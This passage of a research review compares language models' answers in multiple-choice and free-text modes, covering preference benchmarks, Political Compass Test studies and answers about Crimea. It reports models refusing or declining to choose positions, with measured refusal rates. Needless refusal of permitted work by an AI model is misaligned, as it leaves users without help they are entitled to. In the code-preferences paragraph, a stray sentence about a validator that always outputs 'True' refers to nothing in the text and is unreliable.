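The researchers also switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to see which mattered for an answer. The important components overlapped slightly more for facts that the model got right both times than for facts it got right only once (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 is complete overlap). Using measures like this, the researchers could predict which group a fact belonged to about three-quarters of the time, against half by guessing. This shows that the two groups differ internally, but not why. Some difference would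 be expected whatever caused the error, because right and wrong answers contain different words.

### Choosing and writing in current models

Work from 2026 shows that much stronger models can still choose one kind of reply and write another. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when a user's remembered preference should guide its answer. For example, one user wants advice on what to buy at a coffee counter in a market, and the assistant's stored memories show that this person drinks nothing but single-origin coffee poured by hand. The assistant should recommend the hand-poured coffee if the user's wristband has enough credit for it, but set the preference aside if there is only enough for the self-service urn.

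Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list in both situations. When it wrote the reply itself, it again recommended the hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

The test has 1,227 such pairs of situations, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it handles both. All eight models succeeded much more often when choosing than when writing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing a flat. In these tasks, the model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. For example, if a group hasn't said which of two flats it prefers, but a third flat is the best choice either way, the model should pick the third. Software computed the correct answers, so the result didn't depend on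 a judge model. The table shows some of the success rates from both studies.

| Study | Model | Choosing a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| | Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% |
| *Ask, Relax, or Act?* | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 95.6% |
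| | Claude 5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Astra appears in both halves of the table, with a difference of 40 points in one and 3 in the other. The 40-point difference does not cleanly measure the gap between modes, and Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. A model that picked at random from the four replies would succeed on one pair in eight, because one reply is right in the first situation and two are acceptable in the second. Random guessing gives no similar advantage when the model writes its own reply. Written replies must also satisfy the request as a whole, and a judge model scores them and counts even implicit use of the preference.

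The pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times give better evidence. In 71.8 to 92.2 per cent of them, depending on the model, it still used the preference in both of its written replies. The judge's measure of use fell sharply when the researchers removed the stored memories, so the judge was not simply finding the preference everywhere.

A model can fail a similar share of tasks in two modes but still get different results on individual tasks. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, there is little room for this with GPT-6 Astra, which failed 5.4 per cent of the 1,080 tasks when writing and 2.4 per cent when choosing. At most 7.8 per cent of the tasks can have been right in one mode and wrong in the other. For Claude 5 Sonnet, which failed 12.5 per cent when writing and 16.9 per cent when choosing, the limit is about 29 per cent, even though its two totals are only about four points apart.

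These high written scores depended on precise instructions. Under the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra picked the right kind of response in 92.6 per cent of cases, but only 50.8 per cent of its replies passed every check. In the 720 tasks that called for relaxing a constraint, it always picked the right category but always left the resulting action out of the field that the checking software read. When the prompt specified exactly which fields to fill in, 94.4 per cent of replies passed. A researcher who had seen only the results from the original prompts could easily have concluded that the model can identify the right action but cannot carry it out.

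### Prices and code

Some uncontested questions have no single right answer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a user's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, flats and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to find both offers equally good.

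Suppose room A costs $200 and room B costs $260, and the model says that the user would pay up to $250 for A and $330 for B (invented numbers). Room A is worth $50 more to the user than its price and B $70 more, so B is the better offer by $20. If asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the user indifferent, the model should say that it would have to rise by $20. If it says that B would have to be $15 cheaper, the two methods differ by $35 and favour different rooms. In general, if the user would pay v for A and w for B, and their prices are p and q, the model should answer that B's price would have to change by (w − q) − (v − p).

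Ford and colleagues asked six models each question 15 times and compared the averages to reduce sampling noise. The two methods' results differed by more than noise would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In a perfectly consistent model, about 5 per cent would differ that much by chance. The methods clearly favoured different offers in only one to six comparisons per model, so the models mostly disagreed with themselves about how much better an offer was.

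Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable. The calculation assumes that a price affects an offer only by reducing its value by that amount, and a strict budget could violate that assumption. People also state different values when a question is framed differently, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions of a programming style, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two pieces of code in those styles. Some models appeared very consistent, but Qwen3 8B was choosing by position. It chose code that matched its preferred description 90 per cent of the time because the matching code was in the same position as the description. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never stayed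 with the same style. The validator that always outputs "True" has the same flaw.

Commercial models were less affected by order, but their choices of descriptions and code matched even less often: 25 per cent of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35 for Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so these models tended to pick code that went against their stated choice. That isn't always a contradiction, because a programmer can favour extensive comments in general and still dislike a snippet whose comments repeat what each line obviously does. Mokhova and colleagues confirmed that their human experts could tell the styles apart, but did not test whether the experts' choices of descriptions and code matched.

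### Why the size of the gap varies

A list of options can contain an answer that the model would not have written. In *PairPref*, the options included replies that set the preference aside, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this helped the models when they chose from the list. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the detailed instructions for written replies already named the permitted decisions, so the list added less. The list could even mislead a model, since Claude 5 Sonnet made nearly twice as many unnecessary interventions when it chose from four candidates as when it wrote its own answer.

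More explicit instructions also narrowed the difference in *PairPref*, though not by much. When the prompt explained that a preference can be true without applying to the situation, GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing rose from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent.

A model's accuracy also limits how often it can disagree with itself. If it is right 95 per cent of the time in both modes, its answers can differ between modes on at most 10 per cent of tasks. The small models that answered questions from Wikipedia were in most cases right only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so a fact could appear in one answer and not in the other far more often.

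A user's earlier claims in a conversation can also change a model's answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, found that after a small Llama model had accepted a false correction, it gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases when its prompt included the full conversation, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral history replaced that conversation.

### The baseline for political gaps

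A gap between a model's quiz answers and its essays on a political subject is not by itself evidence of political training. The gap has to be compared with a baseline from the same model, using the same generation modes and prompts, on uncontested questions of similar difficulty. There is no standard amount of inconsistency to subtract, because the difference for GPT-6 Astra alone ranged from 3 to 40 points.

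A researcher studying Crimea could run the same closed question and article prompt for Sicily, whose status is uncontested. Suppose the model names Italy in 99 per cent of closed answers and 98 per cent of its articles imply that Sicily is Italian, while the gap between closed answers and articles for Crimea is 30 points (invented numbers). A general difficulty in carrying facts into articles would then explain very little of the Crimea gap. If the gap for Sicily were also large, the researcher would have to look for a cause unrelated to the dispute.

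Even a gap that appears only for Crimea could have causes other than political training. One is that the documents a model learns from disagree about which country Simferopol is in. A second control would be an uncontroversial fact on which documents disagree, such as the length of the Nile. If the model gives one figure in a quiz and another in an essay, conflicting documents may be enough to produce a gap. The absence of a gap for Crimea doesn't rule out political training, because training could have shifted the answers in both modes in the same direction.

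## Do questionnaire answers match the political views in longer text?

People describe language models as left-wing or libertarian based on their scores on political questionnaires. Two studies from 2024 tested whether models take the same positions in longer text, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that models reversed their position on about a third of the propositions, while the other found them fairly consistent.

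### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10. One runs from left to right on economics, and the other runs from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

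The website does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Agreement moves the economic score left on nine propositions and right on nine, but it moves the social score one way on 31 and the other way on 12. A model that agreed with everything would therefore get a social score that looked like a political position.

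Most early studies forced models to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model by February 2024. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option, for example by adding "please choose one of the following". The practical reason was that the test cannot score an answer such as "there are good arguments on both sides". Some researchers also argued that forcing a choice revealed biases that would otherwise stay hidden.

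This argument has some merit, because a forced choice can reveal which way a person may lean on taxes even if they claim to have no opinion. But if a model takes a side only when a prompt rules out every other answer, its choice is weak evidence of what it will write when the prompt allows other answers.

### Answers with and without a forced choice

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave all 62 propositions to ten models at a temperature of zero. They first showed the four options without telling the models to pick one, then added one of four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second told it that it had to pick an option. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. They counted an answer as valid if it chose exactly one option.

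| Model | Valid answers without forcing | What happened with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | All answers valid with every instruction |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | The mildest instruction worked best |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | The same |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% valid |
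| Zephyr 7B | 0% | The mildest instruction worked best |
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers with any instruction |

All 12 earlier studies tested GPT-3.5, which almost never picked an option unless told to. The studies' scores therefore reflect how the model answers under an instruction few users would give.

Röttger and colleagues also read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Another 63 argued for both sides, and 22 argued for one side, although the test had no way to count that leaning.

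Researchers may no longer need to force some newer models to choose an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 took a position in over 90 per cent of its answers, while other systems did so less often. The paper did not use the Political Compass Test's questions, so this figure is not directly comparable with the zeros for GPT-4.

### The same propositions in opinion pieces

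Röttger and colleagues next tested the effects of wording and generation mode on Mistral 7B version 0.1 and the later version of GPT-3.5, the two models that had given the most valid answers. For the multiple-choice test, they wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". GPT-3.5's response to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt used "view" instead of "thoughts".

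These small changes shifted the overall scores substantially. Mistral had an economic score of −3.6 when asked for its "perspective" and −6.0 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. For both models, the gap between the two most distant scores was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quarter with all ten versions, so the test identified the quarter more reliably than the position within it.

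For the free-text test, they asked for the model's opinion in forms such as a personal blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution. They again used ten versions and told the model to clearly agree or disagree. GPT-4 labelled the outputs, and its labels matched human labels in 199 of 200 cases. The table counts propositions out of 62.

| Result | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: rewording alone produced both agreement and disagreement | 23 | 14 |
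| Free text: rewording alone produced both | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the cross-mode gap, which covers 31 per cent of the propositions for GPT-3.5 and 37 per cent for Mistral. Each mode had ten versions of the prompt, so a single wording cannot explain a reversal, though a six-to-four majority counts the same as a unanimous one. On at least one proposition, Mistral agreed in every multiple-choice version and disagreed in every free-text version.

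The last row contains zeros because every reversal went from agreement in the quiz to disagreement in the opinion piece. If the models had held different political views in the two modes, we would expect some reversals in each direction. The pattern suggests that the models generally tend to agree with propositions in a quiz, to disagree with them in an opinion piece, or both. In the 200 outputs that people labelled, the models disagreed with the proposition 79 per cent of the time.

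Röttger and colleagues report that most of the reversals moved the models towards right-wing and libertarian positions. On the economic scale, 66.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0 per cent of Mistral's went from left to right. If these percentages refer to the 19 and 23 reversals, they represent only 4 of 6 propositions and 7 of 10, too few to rule out chance. On the social scale, 11 of 13 and 9 of 13 would have moved towards libertarian positions. But a shift from agreeing to disagreeing would change a model's social score even if its answers did not depend on the propositions' content, because the test scores agreement in the same direction on 31 of its 43 social propositions. The results are therefore much better evidence that the two modes produced different answers than that they produced different ideologies.

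A flaw in the comparison could also have affected the size of the gap. The multiple-choice prompts included the sentence about losing a job and the free-text prompts did not, so some of the agreement in the quiz may have been a response to that pressure. The free-text prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the experiment cannot show how often the models would have stayed neutral in a blog post if the prompts had allowed it.

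### Opposite stances with similar reasons

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *LLM Tropes*. They collected 156,240 responses to the same 62 propositions from six openly available models, using 20 sets of instructions and 21 personas for the model to adopt, such as "far right" or "lower class". Some instructions required the model to choose one of the four options and explain its choice, while others left the form of the answer open. A Mistral model then assigned one of the options to each open answer, with 87 per cent accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

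Llama 3 showed the same pattern as the older models. It mostly agreed with the propositions when it had to choose an option, and disagreed more often in free text. It also gave more neutral answers and refused to answer more often in free text, which Röttger and colleagues had largely prevented by demanding a clear stance. The gap between the two formats widened when the prompt asked for the perspective of someone on the far right. It could shrink for other models and descriptions, so a single figure for the gap would depend on the perspective requested.

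Wright and colleagues also examined the reasons in the responses. For each proposition, they separated supporting responses from opposing ones and split both sets into sentences. A program grouped sentences with similar meanings, kept groups of at least ten sentences, and picked the most typical sentence from each. A language model then removed the picked sentences that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition". They call the remaining recurring justifications *tropes*.

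They found similar tropes across models and prompts, even in responses that took different stances. In an invented example, one response agrees that freer markets make freer people but adds that markets need rules to protect the poor, while another disagrees because markets need those rules. A coder would record opposite stances, though both responses make much the same argument. A model's recorded stance may therefore reverse between a quiz and an essay while its reasoning changes much less.

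The opposite error is also possible, because two responses can share a sentence about protecting the poor and still recommend different policies. The method also discarded 95 per cent of the roughly 570,000 sentences, mostly because they did not belong to a suitable group, so the tropes cover only the models' stock arguments.

### Evidence that models are fairly consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics, and checked much of the material by hand. The topics included controversial ones, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving in the United States. They tested models including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

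They measured four kinds of consistency:

- between paraphrases of one question
- between different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal
- between a multiple-choice answer and free text on the same question
- between translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

The inconsistency score measures how much the shares of support and opposition differ between sets of answers. For each comparison, it is the average distance between each set's shares and the distribution closest to all the sets on average. The score is 0 if every set has the same shares and about 0.46 if a model moves from complete support to complete opposition.

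The larger models were relatively consistent on all four measures. Llama 3 had an average score of 0.19 across questions on the same topic, compared with 0.29 for 84 people who answered questions on controversial American topics. Llama 3's scores varied widely between topics. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. People's scores varied similarly, from 0 to 0.44.

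Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Across questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent, while GPT-4o was only about 17 per cent more consistent. Part of this difference could come from a tendency to answer "yes". "Yes" indicated support in 94 per cent of the questions on uncontroversial American topics, compared with 65 per cent on controversial ones, so a model that always said "yes" would look almost perfectly consistent on the uncontroversial topics. But this tendency can't explain why the models were also more consistent across paraphrases on uncontroversial topics, because rewording a question does not change what "yes" means.

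The study compares how consistent each model is across related questions within each mode. Yi, a Chinese model, was 27 per cent more consistent in multiple choice than in free text, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57 per cent more consistent. These percentages don't measure whether a model gives the same answers in both modes. A model could be perfectly consistent within each mode and still support euthanasia in one and oppose it in the other.

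### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies tested different models. Röttger and colleagues compared modes in GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters, while Moore and colleagues based their favourable conclusion on models with at least 34 billion. Larger models may be more consistent. The topics also differed, since the Political Compass Test consists of provocative statements and Moore and colleagues asked ordinary questions. A tendency to agree with statements would distort answers more on the Political Compass Test.

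The unit of comparison may matter just as much. Röttger and colleagues counted reversals, whereas Moore and colleagues averaged distances. Suppose a model reversed completely on 19 of 62 propositions and gave identical answers on the other 43. On Moore and colleagues' scale, where a complete reversal scores 0.46, the model's average would be 0.46 × 19/62, or about 0.14. That is less than half of what people scored across related questions. The model would therefore look rather consistent, even though it had contradicted itself on almost a third of the propositions.

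The two methods also give different results when probabilities change slightly. If a model's probability of supporting euthanasia falls from 55 to 45 per cent, a researcher who runs it at temperature zero records a full reversal, while one who compares the distributions records a small difference.

The same point weakens the comparison with people. Moore and colleagues had probabilities for the models' multiple-choice answers, read from the option letters, but only the chosen answers from their participants. An undecided person who switched between "yes" and "no" received the full distance, while an equally undecided model received a small one. Models may therefore look more consistent than people partly because the study measured them more finely.

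The two studies also lack a human baseline for the gap between questionnaire answers and longer text. Moore and colleagues compared people with models only on related questions and paraphrases, because it is hard to find participants who will write long answers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects people's answers too and judge that models are clearly less stable, but they did not test people on the same material. The studies therefore don't show how many propositions a person would reverse on if they filled in the Political Compass Test and then wrote 62 blog posts.

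### Newer evidence on wording

Research from 2026 covers newer models and more of the world's disputes, but some of it varies only the wording of the prompt. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them in Asia and the Middle East. They used each model's answer to a direct question as its baseline, then changed the prompt in four ways. A language model labelled the stance of the answers, and 58 of the 60 labels checked were correct.

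| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed | Cases tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an argument for the other side | 45 | 216 | 21% |
| Added arguments for both sides | 37 | 216 | 17% |
| Asked the question from the opposite direction | 27 | 216 | 13% |
| Translated the question into a local language | 30 | 126 | 24% |

At least one change to the prompt altered the stance in 98 of the 216 cases, where a case is one model on one issue. The translations covered 18 issues and seven models. GPT-5, for example, first answered that demands for democracy were the primary driver of the Arab Spring, then answered after a short counterargument that they were not the main motivation.

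The models answered direct questions throughout, so these figures don't measure a gap between generation modes. Some of the changes may not be inconsistencies. It could be reasonable for a model to change its answer after reading an argument, though a single sentence is a weak argument. One pair of "opposite" questions asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can answer "yes" to both without contradiction. Translation also had more chances to register a change, because for disputes between countries with different languages, a change in either language counted.

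Eight models named Ukraine when asked "Who owns Crimea?", and Mistral named Russia. Seven models kept their stance under every change that Alali and colleagues tested. DeepSeek changed its stance under one kind of prompt and Mistral under two. But the prompt with arguments for both sides was about who *should* own Crimea, not who does.

### Newer evidence on the form of the answer

Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass Test with two forms of answer. In the direct version, they compared the probabilities of the four option labels. In the chat version, the model first wrote about the proposition and then chose the option that matched its text. They varied the language, instructions, labels and option order across 300 combinations, but ran the chat version only in English.

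In ordinary chat, the average economic score was 0.65 points further left and the average social score 0.72 points more libertarian than in the direct version. Both differences were small enough that they could reflect no shift. When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. This suggests that reasoning can change the position a test measures, but only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough to compare the direct and chat versions.

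Average scores could also hide reversals that cancel out. The smallest Gemma model chose one of the two "strongly" options for nearly four in five propositions, yet it scored close to the centre because its answers leaned left as often as right, and libertarian as often as authoritarian. It was in effect answering without regard to politics, though its score could be mistaken for moderation.

Another weakness of the chat version was that each model classified its own text. When the text stated an explicit position, the option the model chose matched it 95.0 per cent of the time overall, but only 75.3 per cent of the time for the smallest Gemma model. For that model, an apparent difference between quiz and text could easily be a classification error.

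Two other studies from 2026 come closer to what people do with chatbots. Osman and colleagues had models reply to politicians' posts or share them with a comment. They found that consistency between these outputs and multiple-choice answers varied from model to model. Models refused to answer only in the multiple-choice format. In all three formats, some answers did not address the politician's central claim, and coders could interpret some replies and comments in more than one way. A comment that disagrees with a model's multiple-choice answer may therefore be about something other than that claim.

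*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested models with requests for help writing about issues in the Swedish election. Only 0.9 per cent of the 146,350 outputs were refusals, with rates ranging from 0.1 per cent for Mistral to 2.9 per cent for DeepSeek. The coding scheme had five further labels for the direction and strength of the stance, so an output that complied could still be neutral. The study did not give the same models a questionnaire, so it cannot show whether their answers would match their writing. It does show that refusal rates can differ greatly between everyday writing tasks and the test that GPT-4 would not answer.

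Free text also varies more between runs. In *Framing the Narrative*, repeated runs agreed more often in multiple choice than in short open answers, so some of the disagreement between a single questionnaire answer and a single essay is sampling noise.

### Do questionnaires and essays measure the same thing?

One could object that the comparison is misguided because a request for an essay, unlike a questionnaire, is not a request for an opinion. A speechwriter can draft a speech against a tax she privately supports without being inconsistent. Readers also expect blog posts and opinion columns to attack something, which could explain why the models disagreed with so many propositions when they wrote them.

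The objection is right about many requests. If a user asks for an essay against rent control, the essay is not evidence of the model's own position and shouldn't be compared with a quiz answer. But Röttger and colleagues did not assign a side. Their prompts asked for the model's opinion on the same proposition in both modes. A model that answers "agree" in one mode and argues in the other that the proposition is false has contradicted itself, even if the conventions of a blog post explain why.

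Taken further, the objection is a problem for the questionnaires. If questionnaires and essays measure different things, a questionnaire score is not evidence about the essays, and researchers have to examine the essays directly.

Forced-choice questionnaires are still defensible because some real tasks are also forced choices. Software that moderates comments, for example, may need the model to label each one as hate speech or not. Debevc and colleagues tested whether political positions on the questionnaire carried over to such a task. Instructions to adopt a political persona moved one Gemma model's economic score from −7.42 for a Marxist to +6.94 for a supporter of laissez-faire, a large part of the scale. In hate-speech detection, the effects of personas were modest compared with those of the model's size and the group under attack. A large shift on the questionnaire therefore did not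 imply a large change in hate-speech detection, even though both tasks had a fixed list of answers.

Röttger and colleagues recommend *local* claims, which apply only to the setting tested. "This model is left-wing" would become "asked in English for opinion pieces on housing, this model supported rent control in 70 of 100 runs" (an invented result). Local claims are more accurate, but people use chatbots for too many things to test each one, so an auditor has to generalise at some point. Putting the same propositions to a model in questionnaires and in longer writing tasks, with several wordings and without demanding a stance, would show where a questionnaire can substitute for testing the longer text.

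## Do models describe disputed territories as their own direct answers do?

A user can ask a model who holds legal sovereignty over Crimea or who governs it. The model may also assign Crimea to a country indirectly, by writing "Simferopol, Russia" or by colouring the peninsula on a map. Such labels and maps are hard to compare with the direct answers because they often don't indicate whether they describe legal status or actual control.

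The evidence comes from separate studies, most of which tested only one kind of output. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) asked models to choose between the claimants to the 251 disputed territories in its BorderLines dataset. *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, a forced-choice test by Texty.org.ua and OpenBabylon, covered only Ukraine. The studies also used different models, dates and prompts, so a difference between their results may have little to do with the kind of output.

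| Source | Output | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Castillo Eslava and colleagues | Written answers to three questions | How firmly ChatGPT supported one side in December 2022 |
| Li and colleagues | A choice between claimant countries | Whether the answer changes with the language |
| *What does AI think about Ukraine?* | A choice between four political framings | Which framing a model prefers when it has to pick |
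| *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* | Ratings of agreement with statements | How far language alone moves the ratings |
| LLMpedia | Fact boxes in generated articles | Examples of labels used in passing |
| Dobrovolsky | Maps and dashboards | Examples of structured output |

### Direct answers

On 28 December 2022, Castillo Eslava and colleagues asked ChatGPT what Crimea was, who it should belong to and who had rights over it. ChatGPT described Crimea as part of Ukraine, although currently controlled by Russia, and said that international law gave Ukraine the right to sovereignty. It was more cautious about who should have Crimea, calling its sovereignty "a matter of international dispute", but added that most countries had not recognised the annexation. None of the answers included an argument that might justify Russia's actions.

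These differences in commitment are not contradictions, since a person can be certain that the law favours Ukraine and still be unsure what settlement would be best. Castillo Eslava and colleagues conclude that general questions reveal a model's position better than direct ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had been trained to recognise questions that invite it to take sides. Its answers on the West Bank fit that conclusion, but on Crimea the direct question about rights produced the firmest statement. The researchers found no position in any answer about Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Nine answers from a single day are too few to settle which kind of question best reveals a model's position.

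BorderLines uses closed questions of the form "Is Crimea a territory of A) Russia or B) Ukraine?", in English and in the main language of each claimant. GPT-4's instructions were to say which country "owns" a territory, always choose one of the options, and explain briefly if ownership was unclear.

When asked whose territory Crimea was, GPT-4 chose Russia if the question was in Russian and Ukraine if it was in Ukrainian. The Russian reply added that the international community did not recognise the annexation and that many countries considered Crimea occupied Ukrainian territory. The Ukrainian reply added that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and that the international community considered this illegal. A researcher who recorded only the chosen letter would find a complete reversal, even though the two explanations gave nearly the same facts. The choice of Russia is consistent with its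 explanation only if "territory of" means actual control.

Texty.org.ua and OpenBabylon gave models four possible answers to each question, classified as pro-Ukrainian, Western neutrality, Russian propaganda, and ignorant or dismissive. They tested models that anyone can download, most of which had 3 to 30 billion parameters. Canadian models chose the pro-Ukrainian answer 30.8 per cent of the time on average, French models 26.7 per cent, American models 25.4 per cent and Chinese models 22.1 per cent.

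Models from the same country differed more than these averages suggest, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it will answer. Two of Microsoft's Phi models were among the three that chose the pro-Ukrainian answer most often (38 to 40 per cent), and another was among the three that chose it least often (7 to 18 per cent).

The wording of the options may explain part of the result. Some pro-Ukrainian answers were emotional, such as "Ukraine is heroically holding on", and *What does AI think about Ukraine?* acknowledges that a model may prefer an option that sounds more balanced. On 28 questions, at least 25 of the 27 models picked the answer classified as Russian propaganda. One of these answers justified Russia's seizure of Ukrainian ships near Crimea in 2018 as self-defence. Models from four countries may agree this closely because they learned from similar texts, because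 they respond to the same features of the wording, or both. The published results group the questions by topics such as history and geopolitics, so they do not report answers on Crimea's legal status separately.

### Language and the user

GPT-4's two answers on Crimea were in different languages but the same generation mode. Li and colleagues found that, across the 161 territories for which their dataset names a single country in control, GPT-4 named that country more often when the question was in that country's language. They also changed the instructions to see what would widen or narrow the difference.

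| Instruction to GPT-4 | Named the controlling country, in its own language | In other claimants' languages | Difference in points | Agreement between languages, all territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.9% | 63.2% | 14 | 70.8% |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language it is | 80.6% | 60.3% | 20 | 63.7% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 7 | 72.3% |
| Reason from language and religion | 74.8% | 61.6% | 13 | 76.3% |

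The citizen instruction widened the difference, which is consistent with a model adapting to whoever seems to be asking. But the nationality always matched the language, so both pushed the answer in the same direction. To separate their effects, a researcher would also have to ask in Russian for a Ukrainian citizen's answer and in Ukrainian for a Russian citizen's. The instruction also assigned the nationality to GPT-4, which is not quite the same as a user mentioning where they live.

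The peacekeeper instruction gave GPT-4 a neutral persona and also told it to follow the internationally recognised status of the territory. GPT-4 then chose Ukraine in both languages, which may be due more to the clearer question than to the neutral persona. In Hebrew, however, GPT-4 still assigned the Golan Heights to Israel, although Li and colleagues describe the area as internationally recognised Syrian territory. Across territories without a single controlling country, agreement between languages fell from 65.6 to 56.3 per cent.

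The instruction to reason from language and religion produced the highest agreement, but on poor grounds. Most people in Crimea speak Russian, and 58.3 per cent of the population was ethnically Russian in the 2001 census, according to Veridica's *DISINFORMATION*, a fact-check of claims about the peninsula, but neither fact establishes who owns it. With this instruction, GPT-4 reversed its earlier pattern, choosing Ukraine when asked in Russian and Russia when asked in Ukrainian. Its English answers also matched the dataset less often, 70.8 per cent of the time compared with 79.5 per cent.

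Newer models also answer differently in different languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with its paired statements about the war in 112 languages, ten times each. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100, complete agreement with the Ukrainian side only, to 100, complete agreement with the Russian side only.

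The models favoured Ukraine in every language. The average score, where negative numbers favour Ukraine, was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. The study also assigned each country the scores of its official languages. Dropping any one pair of statements, including either pair about Crimea, hardly changed the resulting order of countries. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian scores tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (the correlation between score and aid was −0.71).

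The study suggests that propaganda in many languages may have entered the training data, though it did not trace any. Poorer model performance in some languages could also contribute. A model that processes a statement poorly may give it a rating near the middle, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine. The score closest to zero was −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with far less written text online than Ukrainian.

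None of these comparisons measures how much a model's direct answers differ from the articles it writes. In an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher collects a model's answers to the legal question and its articles, both in two languages, and records how often each names Ukraine or implies that Crimea is Ukrainian.

| Language | Answers to the legal question | Articles |
|---|---|---|
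| Ukrainian | 98% | 90% |
| Russian | 85% | 70% |

The gap between direct answers and articles is 8 points in Ukrainian and 15 in Russian. Comparing the Ukrainian answers with the Russian articles would give a difference of 28 points, but only part of that would be a cross-mode gap. There is no single correct way to divide the 28 points, because the split depends on which change is counted first. If language is changed first, it accounts for 13 points and mode for the other 15. If mode is changed first, it accounts for 8 points and language for the other 20.

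Researchers also need to control for how questions are worded. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes an Estonian test of models that used neutral, biased and deliberately manipulative questions in English, Estonian and Russian. The subjects included the status of Crimea. A researcher can separate the effect of language from the effect of wording by comparing the same type of question across languages, and different types within one language.

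### Which answer should count as correct?

Russia and Ukraine disagree about both the law and the facts relevant to Crimea's status. The Kyiv Independent, writing from the Ukrainian side, summarises Russia's arguments that it has a historical right to Crimea and that Crimea's residents chose to join the Russian Federation. Ukraine denies that the 2014 referendum had any legal effect. In *Key messages regarding the so called Russian referendum in Crimea* (2025), Ukrainian officials describe the peninsula as occupied and warn that recognising the annexation would undermine the sovereignty of all states. Veridica adds that Russia accepted the existing borders in a 1997 treaty with Ukraine.

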